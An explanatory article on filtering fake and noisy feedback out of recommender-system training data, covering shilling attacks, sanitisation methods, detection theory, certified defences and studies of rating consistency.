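# Filtering suspect feedback out of recommender training data

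## What the training data of a recommender contains and what filtering it means

A recommender system is software that picks items a particular person is likely to want from a large catalogue, such as films on a streaming service, products in a shop or posts in a feed. Most such systems learn from records of what their users did before, and some of those records are misleading. People misclick, buy presents for others and rate things carelessly. Some accounts exist only to move a product up other people's lists or to move a competitor's product down. One defence, called filtering or data sanitisation, is to search for suspect records and remove them before the system learns from them.

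### How a recommender learns from a table

A recommender's training data can be represented as a table with one row per user and one column per item. A filled cell is an interaction, meaning one record of a user acting on an item. Nearly all the cells are empty, and the recommender has to estimate what they would contain. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) used data from the film site MovieLens in which 7,463 users had given 999,799 ratings to 3,404 films, filling only about 4% of the table.

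Collaborative filtering (an unrelated use of the word "filtering") makes the guess by assuming that people who shared tastes in the past will go on sharing them. To predict one user's rating of a film, a version that Lam and Riedl tested looks up the 20 most similar users who have rated it and combines their ratings, with the closest matches counting most. Another version compares items instead of users. Many newer models give every user and every item a short list of numbers and adjust those numbers until the predictions fit the table. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Recommender System*, write the fitting step in a general form:

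total loss = sum, over every (u, i, r) in D, of ψ(f(u, i), r)

Here D is the dataset, r is the feedback that user u gave on item i, f(u, i) is the model's prediction, and ψ measures how far off the prediction is. The value of ψ for a single interaction is its training loss. Fitting the model means finding the f that minimizes the total loss over D. This total counts planted ratings the same way as sincere ones, which is the reason for cleaning D.

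Ratings are explicit feedback because the user states an opinion. Most recommenders now train on implicit feedback, which is behaviour such as clicks, views and purchases that the system treats as a sign of liking. *When Recommendation Denoising Meets Popularity Bias* (Zeng, Lu and Zhang, 2026) notes that implicit feedback is much easier to collect. In an implicit table, a cell holds 1 if the user interacted with the item and 0 otherwise. *From Entity Reliability to Clean Feedback* (2025) explains that either value can mislead, since a 1 may be an accidental click (a false positive) and a 0 may stand for something the user would have liked but never saw (a false negative). Filtering can only help with false positives, because a false negative leaves no record to remove.

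With implicit feedback, the prediction is usually a probability p that the user likes the item, and a standard training loss for a recorded interaction, such as a click, is −log p. The loss is about 0.1 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. A high loss means the click does not fit what the model has learned so far, either because the click was a mistake or because the model has not yet learned that part of the user's taste.

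### What the measures count

To test a recommender, researchers hide some of each user's interactions, train on the rest, and check whether the hidden items appear among the user's top K recommendations. Recall@K is the share of hidden items that do. If the researchers hid four films and two appear in the top ten, Recall@10 is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues define the hit ratio as the same kind of fraction, calculated over all the hidden items in the test. NDCG@K also takes account of position. Each hidden item that appears in the list scores 1/log₂(rank + 1), so an item in first place scores 1 and an item in third place scores 0.5. The total is then divided by the highest total the list could have reached.

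Researchers who study attacks apply the same measures to the target item, the one an attacker wants to promote or demote. A high hit ratio for a promoted item is bad because it means the item has reached many users' lists. Researchers commonly pick an unpopular target whose score before the attack is close to zero, so that the score afterwards fairly estimates the attack's effect.

None of these numbers is a complete check. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which planted data adds a hit for one user and removes one for another, so the overall hit ratio stays the same even though both users' lists have changed.

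A filter's false alarm rate is the share of genuine users or interactions that it removes, and its miss rate is the share of fake or noisy ones that it leaves in. The usual baseline for a filter is plain training, which means fitting the model to all the data without filtering or reweighting. Papers often call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM).

### Honest noise and poisoning

Lam and Riedl showed that an attack may barely change the usual measures. They added between 25 and 100 fake users to the MovieLens data. In the more sophisticated version, each fake user gave the top rating to 22 target films and rated every other film close to its average, to resemble as many real people as possible. With 100 fake users and the recommender that compares users, the number of target films in a typical top-40 list rose by 1,918%, from 0.57 to roughly 11.5. The mean absolute error, which is the average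 gap between predicted and actual ratings, rose by only 0.019 on a five-point scale, so an operator who watched only accuracy could easily have missed the attack. The attack had much less effect on the recommender that compares items, where the number of target films per list rose from 0.24 to about 0.5.

The hundred accounts in this attack were 1.3% of all users, but they supplied about a quarter of all ratings because each one rated the entire catalogue. The paper concedes that anyone looking for accounts with absurd numbers of ratings would have caught them, and predicts that real attacks will be subtler. It calls for better detection tools but does not offer a filter.

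Work on such attacks was then only about two years old. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) traces the first discussion to O'Mahony and co-authors in 2002. In 2006, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre treated careless ratings and deliberate manipulation as two classes of noise in a rating database, natural and malicious, and proposed to find and remove both. Later surveys have kept this division.

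Honest noise is feedback from real users that misstates their taste, such as an accidental click or a toy bought for a nephew. These errors are largely independent from one user to the next, so they tend to scatter over many items, though not evenly. Zeng and colleagues count biased exposure and an item's position on the page among the causes, and an item in the top slot will presumably collect stray clicks from many people.

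Poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data to change what the system recommends. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write the attacker's task as two nested problems. In the inner problem, the platform fits the model to the genuine data plus the planted data. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the planted data so that the resulting model serves the attack as well as possible.

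The attacker creates or takes over accounts and gives each one a fake profile. The profile contains the target item and filler items meant to make the account look ordinary. Cheng and colleagues report that attackers usually match the number of fillers to the average in the dataset. Most attacks are meant to promote the target ("push") or demote it ("nuke"), while some are meant only to spoil the recommendations for everybody.

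Misclicks and fake profiles leave different traces. A misclick looks odd beside the rest of the person's history. A fake profile has no sincere history to compare with, and each of its ratings may look plausible alone, but agreement between accounts can reveal it. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018), which studies text classifiers and similar models, makes the general point that anomaly detectors suit bad points that arise independently and are much less suited to points that an attacker has coordinated. Good performance on misclicks is therefore very weak evidence that a filter will catch fake accounts.

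### Filtering, defined

The term "data sanitization" came to this field from network security. Koh and colleagues credit it to *Casting out Demons*, a 2008 paper by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, credits the same group with the first sanitization procedure for data without labels. The group worked on intrusion detectors, programs that learn what normal network traffic looks like and flag departures from it. If the training traffic already contains an attack, the detector learns it as normal. Cretu and colleagues therefore added a phase before training. They cut the traffic into slices of a few hours, trained a small model on each slice, used all the small models to classify every packet, and discarded the packets that too many models classified as abnormal.

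For a recommender, Wang and colleagues define the operation in a way that reduces to two lines:

D′ = filter(D)
θ* = the parameters θ that minimise the loss on D′

The parameters θ are the numbers inside the model. Filtering replaces D with D′ and leaves the model and loss unchanged. Plain training is the case where D′ = D.

Filters vary, but Koh and colleagues describe a typical sequence. The defender fits an anomaly detector to the full dataset, scores every point, removes those past a threshold (say, the most anomalous 5%), and trains on the rest. This method has two weaknesses. The threshold removes 5% of the data whether or not 5% is bad, and the planted points affect what counts as normal because the detector is fitted to data that includes them.

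Filters also differ in what they remove. Some remove whole users, which makes sense against fake profiles because an attacker's ratings of filler items are as false as the rating of the target. But a false alarm then deletes a real user's entire history. Other filters remove single interactions, which suits honest noise, where the user is real and most of the record is fine. Against a fake profile, such a filter may delete the target rating but leave the filler ratings, which still affect which users and items look similar.

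Timing matters too. A filter in the strict sense runs before training and leaves behind a fixed, smaller dataset. Other methods drop interactions while the model trains. Wang and colleagues describe one that sets a new loss threshold at every training step and ignores whatever lies above it, so a click can drop out at one step and come back later. Reweighting keeps the suspect interaction but gives it less influence. Zeng and colleagues show that for recorded interactions all of this fits into one formula, in which each training loss gets a weight w:

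total loss = sum of w(u, i) × loss(u, i)

If w = 1 for every example, this is plain training. Using only weights of 0 and 1 is filtering, and using weights in between is reweighting. The experiments in *Semantics-Aware Denoising* (2026) give a small example of reweighting working better than filtering. Discarding suspect clicks entirely (a minimum weight of 0) hurt the recommendations, and a minimum weight of 0.4 worked best. The proposed explanation is that some of the suspect clicks came from people trying something new.

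Robust training is the broader category, covering any change to the training procedure that makes the model less sensitive to bad data. Surveys often include reweighting and dropping data during training in this category. It also includes methods that delete nothing, such as training the model against small worst-case disturbances or, as Zhang and colleagues describe, adding artificial users whose profiles counterbalance the fake ones.

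### A worked example

Suppose a recommender scores an item by its average rating. Four honest users have rated it 1, 2, 2 and 3. An attacker then plants six ratings of 5.

| What goes into the average | Result |
|---|---|
| The four honest ratings | 2.0 |
| Honest ratings plus six planted 5s (no filter) | 3.8 |
| After a perfect filter | 2.0 |
| After a filter that removes all the 5s and also the honest 3 | 1.67 |
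| After a filter that misses two of the 5s | 3.0 |
| All ten ratings, with each 5 at weight 0.4 | 3.13 |
| After a filter that removes the three ratings farthest from the average | 4.71 |

The false alarm does some harm, but far less than the attack did, because 1.67 is 0.33 from the truth and 3.8 is 1.8 from it. On these numbers, a filter that makes some mistakes is well worth having. The last row is worrying because the filter makes the attack stronger. It removes the ratings farthest from 3.8, the average of all ten, and those are the honest 1 and the two honest 2s.

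This happens because the planted ratings are a majority on this item. Cretu and colleagues state that their method assumes attacks are a small minority of the data. That assumption is usually reasonable for a whole platform, but it may not hold for one obscure item. Of the 22 films that Lam and Riedl targeted, one had no ratings yet and two others had fewer than ten. In the recommender that compares users, the less popular films were also easier to push.

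### The general case for and against

The main advantage of filtering is that it does not depend on the model. In the earlier paper *Data Sanitization*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues applied the same filtering procedure to two quite different intrusion detectors. Before filtering, both detectors missed every worm packet in the test traffic because their training data contained the same worm. Once the data was filtered, one detector caught all of the worm packets and the other caught about 77%. By this argument, a platform could keep the same filter even if it replaced its recommendation model every year.

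Cleaning the data once also protects every later use of it. A shop may use the same log for its main recommender, a "similar items" list and next season's stock planning, but a robust training method built into the recommender protects only the recommender. A filter that runs before training also produces a list of removals that staff can inspect, dispute and reverse. NIST adds that an organisation can protect a sanitised dataset by checking where it came from and whether anyone has altered it since. All of this is hard to do when the training method ignores different interactions from one step to the next.

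Ideally, a filter would use the probability that a recorded click reflects real liking. Zeng and colleagues point out that nobody can work out this probability from the log alone, because the log doesn't record what the user thought. The same recorded clicks could come from someone who likes obscure documentaries or from someone who clicked by mistake. Every filter has to rely on an assumption, such as that high training loss means noise, and is only as accurate as that assumption.

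A filter that is rarely wrong can still remove more genuine users than fake ones. Zhang and colleagues warn that lowering the threshold for suspicion catches more fraudsters but also more genuine users. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 accounts are fake, and a filter misses 10% of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. It removes 90 fake accounts and 198 genuine ones. The platform can archive the deleted records, but the 198 people still get recommendations from a model trained without their history.

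Attackers can also try to stay below the threshold. For hidden triggers planted in other kinds of models, NIST notes that sanitisation works better when the attacker controls a fairly large part of the training data and less well against stealthy attacks.

In the early intrusion experiments, Cretu and colleagues cautioned that sanitisation would also remove rare but legitimate events, which might increase false alarms. For the detector that reached 77%, the share of harmless traffic it flagged rose from 0.84% to 6.64%. Their remedy was to send every flagged packet to a slower, closely monitored server that could tell whether it was really an attack, but a recommender has no equivalent way to check whether someone meant to click.

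## Theory: when removing data can help and what limits it

A filter can remove far more genuine users than fake ones and still leave cleaner data behind. Suppose a platform has 100,000 users, 1,000 of them fake, and a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine users. Filtering removes 900 fake users and 4,950 genuine ones, but the share of fakes in the data still falls from 1% to about 0.1%.

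### The arithmetic of removal

Filtering multiplies the ratio of fake to genuine users by (miss rate) / (1 − false alarm rate). Here that is 0.10 / 0.95, or about 0.105, no matter how many fakes there were at the start. How clean the data becomes therefore depends almost entirely on the miss rate. The number of genuine users lost for each fake removed depends mostly on the false alarm rate and on how rare fakes are, as the same detector shows on three platforms of 100,000 users:

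| Fake users at the start | Fakes removed | Genuine users removed | Fake share afterwards | Genuine users lost per fake removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 4,995 | 0.01% | 55.5 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 0.11% | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 1.16% | 0.5 |

The last column also gives the break-even point. With 1,000 fakes, removal is worth it if the average fake account does more than 5.5 times as much harm as the loss of the average genuine one. A concentrated attack could plausibly do that much harm, since Lam and Riedl needed only 100 accounts to put about eleven target films into a typical top-40 list. If there is no attack, the filter only does harm, and the platform often can't tell whether it is under attack.

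False alarms harm both the removed users and everybody else. The harm to everybody else is small if the false alarms are random. Losing 5% of the ratings at random raises the standard error of an item's average (the typical size of its chance variation) by about 2.6%. If the false alarms fall mainly on people with one unusual taste, others who share that taste lose much more than 5% of the data useful to them. A platform could reduce the harm to the removed users by still using their ratings for their own recommendations but not for other people's.

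The fake share across the platform can also be a misleading measure of success, because a 90% detection rate may be far too low for items with few genuine ratings. Suppose all 1,000 fakes give a 5 to one item whose genuine ratings average 3. If the item has 10,000 genuine ratings, the attack raises its average to 3.18 and the filter lowers it to 3.02. If it has only 100 genuine ratings, the attack raises the average to 4.82 and the filter lowers it only to 4.03, because the 100 remaining fakes outnumber the 95 remaining genuine ratings.

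### Why every filter needs an added assumption

All of this takes the error rates as given. To estimate them, or to build the detector at all, someone has to know which records are genuine. For honest noise, the missing quantity is the probability that a recorded click reflects real liking, which Zeng and colleagues write as

P(Y* = 1 | Ȳ = 1, u, i)

where Ȳ = 1 means that the log shows user u interacting with item i, and Y* = 1 means that the user really likes the item. It is not identifiable, meaning that different truths can produce exactly the same log.

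Suppose a platform shows an item to 1,000 people and 100 click. It may be that 100 people like the item and all of them clicked, or that only 50 like it and clicked, while another 50 clicked by accident. The log is identical in both cases. Showing the item to a million people would give a more precise click rate, but that rate would still fit both explanations. Only outside information can distinguish them, such as a follow-up survey or a reliable limit on how often people misclick.

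Fake profiles raise the same difficulty. A hundred fans of an obscure documentary might join in one week to give it top marks, and a hundred purchased accounts could produce the same data. Filters usually rely on one of the following assumptions to tell them apart.

Genuine users mostly resemble one another, so a record far from the rest is probably bad. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) offers some theoretical support for this. It summarises the guarantee behind several robust methods, which is that they will identify a single data point as an outlier if it has a large effect on the model. The guarantee covers only single points, but an attacker can spread the effect over many accounts. Genuine users with rare tastes are also outliers.

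**Coordination is suspect.** Genuine users act more or less independently, so accounts that agree too closely are probably under common control. This can conflict with the outlier assumption, because accounts in a tight cluster have close neighbours and so look ordinary to some outlier detectors. Fan groups can trigger false alarms. An attacker can also make the accounts differ. Cheng and Hurley (2009) showed this in *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, using profiles that had little in common.

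The **small-loss assumption** is that a recorded click is less likely to be genuine the higher its training loss. Zeng and colleagues call this a modelling heuristic, not a property of how the data arise. They also prove that relying on it shifts training signal towards popular items whenever genuine interactions with long-tail items tend to have higher losses. The assumption is also weak against poisoning because, as Koh and colleagues note, planted points may have low loss once the model has learned from them.

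### The best detector when everything is known

Suppose the defender did know how both groups behave. Let f₀(x) be the probability that a genuine user produces profile x, and f₁(x) the probability that a fake one does. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, gives the best possible detector. Compute the likelihood ratio

Λ(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

and flag the profile if Λ(x) is above a threshold. No other detector with the same false alarm rate has a lower miss rate.

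Suppose every fake user gives a certain film the top rating and one genuine user in 200 does the same. Then Λ = 200 for anyone who gave it that rating. If 1% of users are fake, the odds that such an account is fake rise from 1 to 99 before looking at the profile to 200 to 99 afterwards, a probability of about two thirds. If keeping a fake does ten times as much harm as losing a genuine user, the best threshold for Λ is 99/10 = 9.9, so this account should be removed.

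Even this detector is limited by how different the groups are. For any detector,

miss rate + false alarm rate ≥ 1 − d

where d is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two groups assign to any one set of profiles. The detector in the opening example has error rates that add up to 0.15, so it can exist only if d is at least 0.85. If fake profiles followed exactly the same distribution as genuine ones, d would be 0, and catching 90% of the fakes would mean flagging 90% of the genuine users.

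In practice the defender knows neither distribution. In the MovieLens data that Lam and Riedl used, each of 3,404 films is either unrated or has one of five ratings, so the number of possible profiles has about 2,650 digits. That is too many to estimate f₀ by counting how often each profile occurs, so the defender has to assume a simpler structure and fit it to a log that may already contain fakes. The attacker chooses f₁ and can change it after learning about the detector.

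The film example also assumed that the defender knew which film the attacker wanted to promote. Otherwise, the detector has to treat every film as a possible target. Many genuine users have given top marks to a film that few others liked, so a detector that searches the whole catalogue will flag many genuine ratings.

Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009), in *Statistical attack detection*, found that the standard fake-profile attacks of the time were easy to detect. They could construct effective attacks that escaped the existing detectors, but a more carefully designed statistical detector caught those as well. They left open whether a profile can be statistically identical to a genuine one and still work as an attack. These aims conflict to some extent, because an account that behaves exactly like a random genuine user gives the target item no special support. But the attacker may need only a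 small departure from normal behaviour if the accounts are numerous or the target item has few ratings.

### A bound on the damage after outlier removal

A defender who can't identify the fakes might still limit their effect. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, derived such a limit for classifiers, models that sort examples into classes. Their attacker sees all n clean training points, knows the defence and adds εn points. The defender discards every point outside an allowed region F and trains on the rest.

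Their result bounds the average loss of the trained model on new, clean data. For any comparison model θ,

test loss ≲ (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any point in F)

The sign ≲ means "at most, approximately". The argument is fairly short:

1. With enough data and a suitably restrained model, the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data.
2. Losses are never negative, so the loss on the clean data is no more than the loss on the clean and surviving planted data together.
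3. Training picks the model with the smallest combined loss, so its combined loss is no higher than that of θ.
4. Every planted point that survives lies in F, so the attacker can add at most ε times the largest loss θ has there.

Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 1.5 on any point the filter lets through. With 3% planted data, the bound is 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.095. With 30%, it is 0.50, but a stricter filter that cut the maximum loss to 0.3 would lower it to 0.14. So a filter can help even if it never catches a cleverly placed point, as long as it forces the attacker to use points that do little damage.

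The paper's algorithm finds a good comparison model by alternating between picking the most damaging allowed point for the current model and adjusting the model to account for it. The points it picks also form an actual attack, so the damage they do is a lower limit on the worst case. If the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, so training can't get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest) and the filter is fixed, the upper and lower limits converge as the dataset grows.

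The researchers first tested an "oracle" filter that was given the true centre of each class and removed points too far from it. On two image datasets, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% planted data, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. On film reviews from IMDB, 3% planted data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contained 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was favourable, so the attacker could vary the planted data widely without the filter removing it.

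A real filter has to estimate the centres from data that may include planted points. With up to 5% planted data, the image datasets were still safe. At 30%, the attack moved the estimated centres and therefore the allowed region. Error in telling handwritten 1s from 7s rose from 1% to 40%.

There are good reasons to doubt that the bound would protect a recommender. A table with thousands of items, most of them irrelevant to any one prediction, seems closer to the film reviews than to the digits. Many recommenders learn a list of numbers for each user and another for each item, then multiply the two. This makes the loss non-convex, and Steinhardt and colleagues state that their upper bounds fail in that case. The bound also applies to average loss, and Lam and Riedl's attack filled people's recommendation lists with its targets while barely changing the average error.

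The bound also requires that filtering the clean data hardly changes the model. In the paper's illustration, each threshold sits at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each test rejects 30% of the genuine points. Such losses matter more for recommenders because people's tastes are less interchangeable than images of a handwritten 7. Calculating the bound requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

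### Limiting influence and the price in information

Resnick and Sami took a different route, which was to let anyone rate but make them earn influence. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008), summarise their Influence Limiter, introduced in 2007, and a 2008 theorem on what any such protection must cost. The method uses the order in which ratings arrive. For recommendations to one target user T (here a person, not a promoted item), it works as follows:

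1. Every rater starts with a small balance of c/n, where n is the number of fake identities the system should withstand and c is the total damage it will tolerate.
2. When a rater scores an item that T has not yet rated, the system works out how far this would move the prediction for T.
3. It shrinks the move until the largest error it could add is no bigger than the rater's balance.
4. When T rates the item, the system adds to the balance any reduction in error that the move caused, or subtracts any increase.

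Suppose c = 1, n = 100, and error is the squared gap between the prediction and the truth. T either likes an item (1) or doesn't (0), and the prediction before the rater's input is always 0.5. The rater always proposes 0.9, and T likes every item. On the first item, the system lets the prediction move only to 0.51. On the next six items, it moves to 0.52, 0.54, 0.57, 0.62, 0.71 and 0.81, and from the eighth item onwards the rater has full influence. A rater who starts by misleading T uses up the balance of 0.01 and then has no influence.

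Each rater can do at most c/n net damage, so n fake accounts can do at most c in total. Resnick and Sami call a system with this property (n, c)-robust. The guarantee holds under mild technical conditions on the attacker's strategy and doesn't require most raters to be honest. It also gives a rater who wants influence a reason to rate honestly.

To provide this protection, the system ignores most of what honest newcomers' early ratings could have contributed. Resnick and Sami prove that the total information lost from each rater grows no faster than the logarithm of n/c. In the example above, guarding against 10,000 fakes instead of 100 would delay a rater's full influence from the eighth item to the fifteenth.

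Their 2008 theorem shows that this loss is unavoidable. Any (n, c)-robust algorithm must, in the worst case, discard at least on the order of log(n/c) information from each genuine rater. The proof uses attackers who rate at random. Among 1,000 accounts that toss a coin for every rating, about one will be right ten times in a row. A system that fully trusted anyone with ten correct ratings would therefore trust a random guesser, so it must also limit its trust in a knowledgeable rater with the same record. With more fake accounts, the longest lucky streak grows, and genuine raters must wait longer to be fully trusted. If the number of fakes has no limit, the system must discard everything that genuine raters contribute.

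The theorem covers any algorithm that meets the robustness condition, including a filter that deletes suspects outright. Better detectors can reduce false alarms, but some loss of genuine information is unavoidable as long as the system judges people only by their ratings. Phone checks or payment records could help by reducing the number of fake accounts an attacker can afford, but the logarithm limits the benefit. With c = 1, cutting the possible fakes from a million to a thousand would only halve the loss.

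The assumptions about feedback are probably harder to meet than those about identities. The system can measure whether a rater was helpful only if T later rates the same item sincerely. Users in Lam and Riedl's data had rated an average of about 134 films, and two people who picked 134 of the 3,404 films at random would share about five. Real users overlap more because they tend to rate popular films, but many pairs would never get through the waiting period. Resnick and Sami allow T to be a group of users who all receive the same recommendations, which increases overlap but makes the recommendations less personal. If T's feedback consists of clicks, a misclick can reward a bad rater, and T is more likely to click on items the system already shows.

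The guarantee also covers only the immediate change in a prediction. An attacker might submit a rating that does little immediate harm but distorts how the system interprets later ratings. Resnick and Sami regard this as a more serious threat for recommenders than for prediction markets, where their idea came from, because an attacker who knows the recommendation algorithm can work out the later effects in advance.

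### Guarantees that don't single out suspects

Some recommenders can limit manipulation without deciding who is fake. Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, studied "linear" algorithms, whose predictions amount to a weighted mixture of what honest data alone and manipulated data alone would give. As a user rates more products, it becomes clearer which of the two describes that user better, and the weight on the manipulated part shrinks. If manipulators supply a fraction r of the data and the user has already rated k products, then

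distortion ≤ (1/k) × ln(1/(1 − r))

Distortion measures how far, on average, the manipulated data shifts the predicted probabilities. The share of correct like-or-dislike predictions drops by at most the square root of half the distortion. If manipulators supply 10% of the data (r = 10%) and the user has rated 21 products (k = 21), the drop is at most five percentage points, so a system that was right 80% of the time would still be right at least 75% of the time. If manipulators supplied half the data, the user would have to rate about 139 products for the same protection.

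The bound holds however the manipulators coordinate, but it doesn't hold in general for methods that look up similar users, since an attacker's profiles can remain among a user's nearest neighbours no matter how many products the user rates. The bound is also an average over products, so the damage to one promoted product could be much larger. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) presents a later protocol that guarantees that adding malicious users, or users with different tastes, does very little damage.

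*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gets a guarantee by voting. It draws many random samples of s users each, trains a separate recommender on each sample, and recommends the N items that appear most often in the recommenders' lists. If fakes are few and the samples are small, most samples contain no fakes. With 943 genuine users and 10 fakes, a random sample of 20 avoids every fake about 81% of the time, compared with 33% for a sample of 100. Smaller samples are therefore safer, but they give each recommender less data to learn from.

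Under the (e, r) guarantee, at least r items from a chosen set stay in the user's top N as long as there are at most e fake users, however they rate. The set could be the items the user would have seen without an attack. To prove this, Jia and colleagues compare the rth strongest item in the set with the (N − r + 1)th strongest item outside it. If the inside item stays ahead, at most N − r outside items can beat it, so at least r of the inside items must make the list. The theorem gives a margin large enough to withstand any e fake profiles, and r is the largest number for which the observed votes exceed that margin.

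In tests on MovieLens data with no attack, PORE recommended about as well as an ordinary recommender trained on everyone. It doesn't flag or delete anybody, so no genuine user's history is removed by mistake. The protection still loses some information, because each model that votes is trained on only a sample of the genuine users. Computing r requires a clean rating table, so the method is easier to certify on a benchmark than on a live platform. Jia and colleagues designed the guarantee for attacks that try to ruin recommendations in general. If it protects nine items in a list of ten, the remaining place could still go to the product an attacker wants to promote.

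## User studies: how consistent honest feedback is

A filter using only the log can't distinguish a sincere click from a mistake, but the person who clicked often can. Researchers have therefore asked people to rate the same film again, or to say whether they liked a video they had just watched. If someone gives a film four stars in March and two in April, researchers can conclude that at least one of those ratings is a poor guide to their present taste, without inferring it from other people's behaviour.

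### Rating the same film again

Hill and co-authors showed in 1995 that people are inconsistent when they rate the same film more than once. In 2009, Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver measured the size of this inconsistency by asking 118 people to rate the same 100 films in three sessions, with at least a day between the first two and at least 15 days between the last two. They compared sessions using the root-mean-square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between a person's two ratings of a film, taken over all people and films. RMSE gives more weight to large differences than the mean absolute error does.

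The results ranged from 0.557 to 0.816 on a five-star scale, depending on the comparison. If every disagreement had been exactly one star, the lower figure would mean that people changed 31% of their ratings, and the higher one 67%.

Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had people rate film trailers several times. Only 35% of participants gave the same ratings every time. About half gave the same trailer two different ratings, and 15% gave it three or more. A filter that removed every user who ever contradicted themselves would remove most of these participants.

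### The magic barrier

Inconsistent ratings also limit any recommender's measured accuracy. Suppose a user gives a film 3 stars one month and 5 the next. A system that predicts 4 is off by one star both times, so its RMSE is 1, the lowest possible for a single prediction. A system that predicts 3 is right once and off by two stars once, so its RMSE is √(4/2), or 1.41. If the same user gives a second film 4 stars both times, the best possible RMSE over the two films is √((1 + 0)/2), or 0.71.

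Researchers call this limit the magic barrier, a name that Herlocker and co-authors introduced in 2004 after noticing that well-tuned recommenders all ended up with about the same error. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive it by treating each rating as the user's long-run average for that film plus a random error that averages zero. The best prediction is then the long-run average, and what remains is

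barrier = √(average variance of a user's ratings of the same item)

where the average runs over user-item pairs, weighted by how likely each pair is to occur.

Estimating the barrier requires repeated ratings. For a 2012 paper, Said and co-authors collected them on Moviepilot, a commercial film site that then had over a million users and more than 10 million ratings. From mid-April to early May 2011, participants gave new opinions on films drawn at random from those they had already rated, using the same scale of 0 to 10 in half-point steps. The new opinions did not appear in their profiles or affect their recommendations. The researchers kept everyone who gave at least 20 opinions, which left 306 users and 6,299 opinions on 2,329 films.

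The published procedure uses the squared distance of each rating from the average of a user's two ratings of a film. With only two ratings, that average is closer to them than the true long-run average would be, so if the errors are independent, the estimated barrier comes out about 29% too low. People who remember their first rating and repeat it also lower the estimate. A change in taste between the two ratings raises it, although neither rating was a mistake when the user gave it.

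The 2009 figures also compare one noisy rating with another. A perfect recommender would have a smaller error because it would predict the long-run average. Dividing the range of 0.557 to 0.816 by √2 gives a barrier of roughly 0.39 to 0.58 stars.

The barrier varies from one round of ratings to the next. Jasberg and Sizov scored three recommenders on each round of their trailer ratings and got three different rankings. One recommender was optimal by construction, yet it came last in some rounds. If all ratings have the same standard deviation σ, their formula gives the barrier a standard deviation of about σ/√(2N), where N is the number of test ratings. With σ = 0.6, that is 0.04 stars for 100 ratings and 0.004 for 10,000. If a filter lowers the error by 0.01 on a small test set, the drop may therefore be due to chance.

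A high barrier doesn't show that filtering is worthwhile. The barrier comes from noise in the test ratings, which cleaning the training data doesn't change. In training, independent errors partly cancel. If each rating has a random error of about 0.5 stars, the average of 100 ratings has an error of about 0.05. Noise does more harm for new users and long-tail items (those with few interactions) because there are few ratings to average, but deleted ratings are also hardest to replace there. Al Jurdi, Bou Abdo and colleagues (2021) make a related complaint about the literature in *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems*. They argue that Herlocker and co-authors were discussing how to evaluate recommenders and never showed that reducing noise improves them.

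Asking every user to rate items twice takes a lot of effort, so Said and Bellogín tried to identify inconsistent users from their existing ratings. Their "coherence" score measures how consistently a user rates films that share a feature such as genre. The score correlated with the barrier measured on Moviepilot, and recommenders made smaller errors for more coherent users. Said and Bellogín used it to train separate models for "easy" and "difficult" users. They could check it against repeated ratings on only one dataset. Using it to decide whose ratings to delete seems risky, because someone who sincerely loves a few horror films and hates the rest would score as incoherent.

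### Clicks and stated satisfaction

Platforms ask a sample of users about an item and compare the answers with what those users did, because asking somebody to repeat a click makes little sense.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes randomized surveys in the video feed that drew thousands of responses a day to the question "How well does this video match your interests?" The company's earlier rules for inferring interests had a precision of 48.3%, so slightly less than half of the interests they identified were correct. That is poor, but it does not mean that half of all views are noise, because a video can be a mediocre match for someone's interests and still be worth watching. The precision also depends on how good a match has to be before it counts.

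At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, behaviour and stated satisfaction agree on average. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question shown under some videos, "Are you satisfied with this video?", with "uncertain" as a third option so that viewers didn't have to force an answer. Viewers who chose "satisfied" engaged with that video more than they usually did, and those who chose "dissatisfied" engaged less. Behaviour therefore carries some information about satisfaction that a filter can use, but an average difference between the groups isn't enough to identify which individual views to remove.

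Short viewing or reading time is a particularly doubtful sign of a bad click, though filtering experiments often use it to label noise. Chang, Montazer and colleagues (2026), who work on YouTube Shorts, point out in *Mend the Measurement Gap* that a short watch may mean the viewer disliked the video, got what they wanted quickly or was skipping ahead in search of something else. News presumably has the same problem, since a reader who opens a match report for the score can leave satisfied after five seconds. Long watches are ambiguous too, because some people let the video run.

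Video length complicates any cutoff on viewing time. A filter that deletes views under ten seconds will remove many complete views of short videos, while one that requires viewers to finish half the video will favour short videos over long ones.

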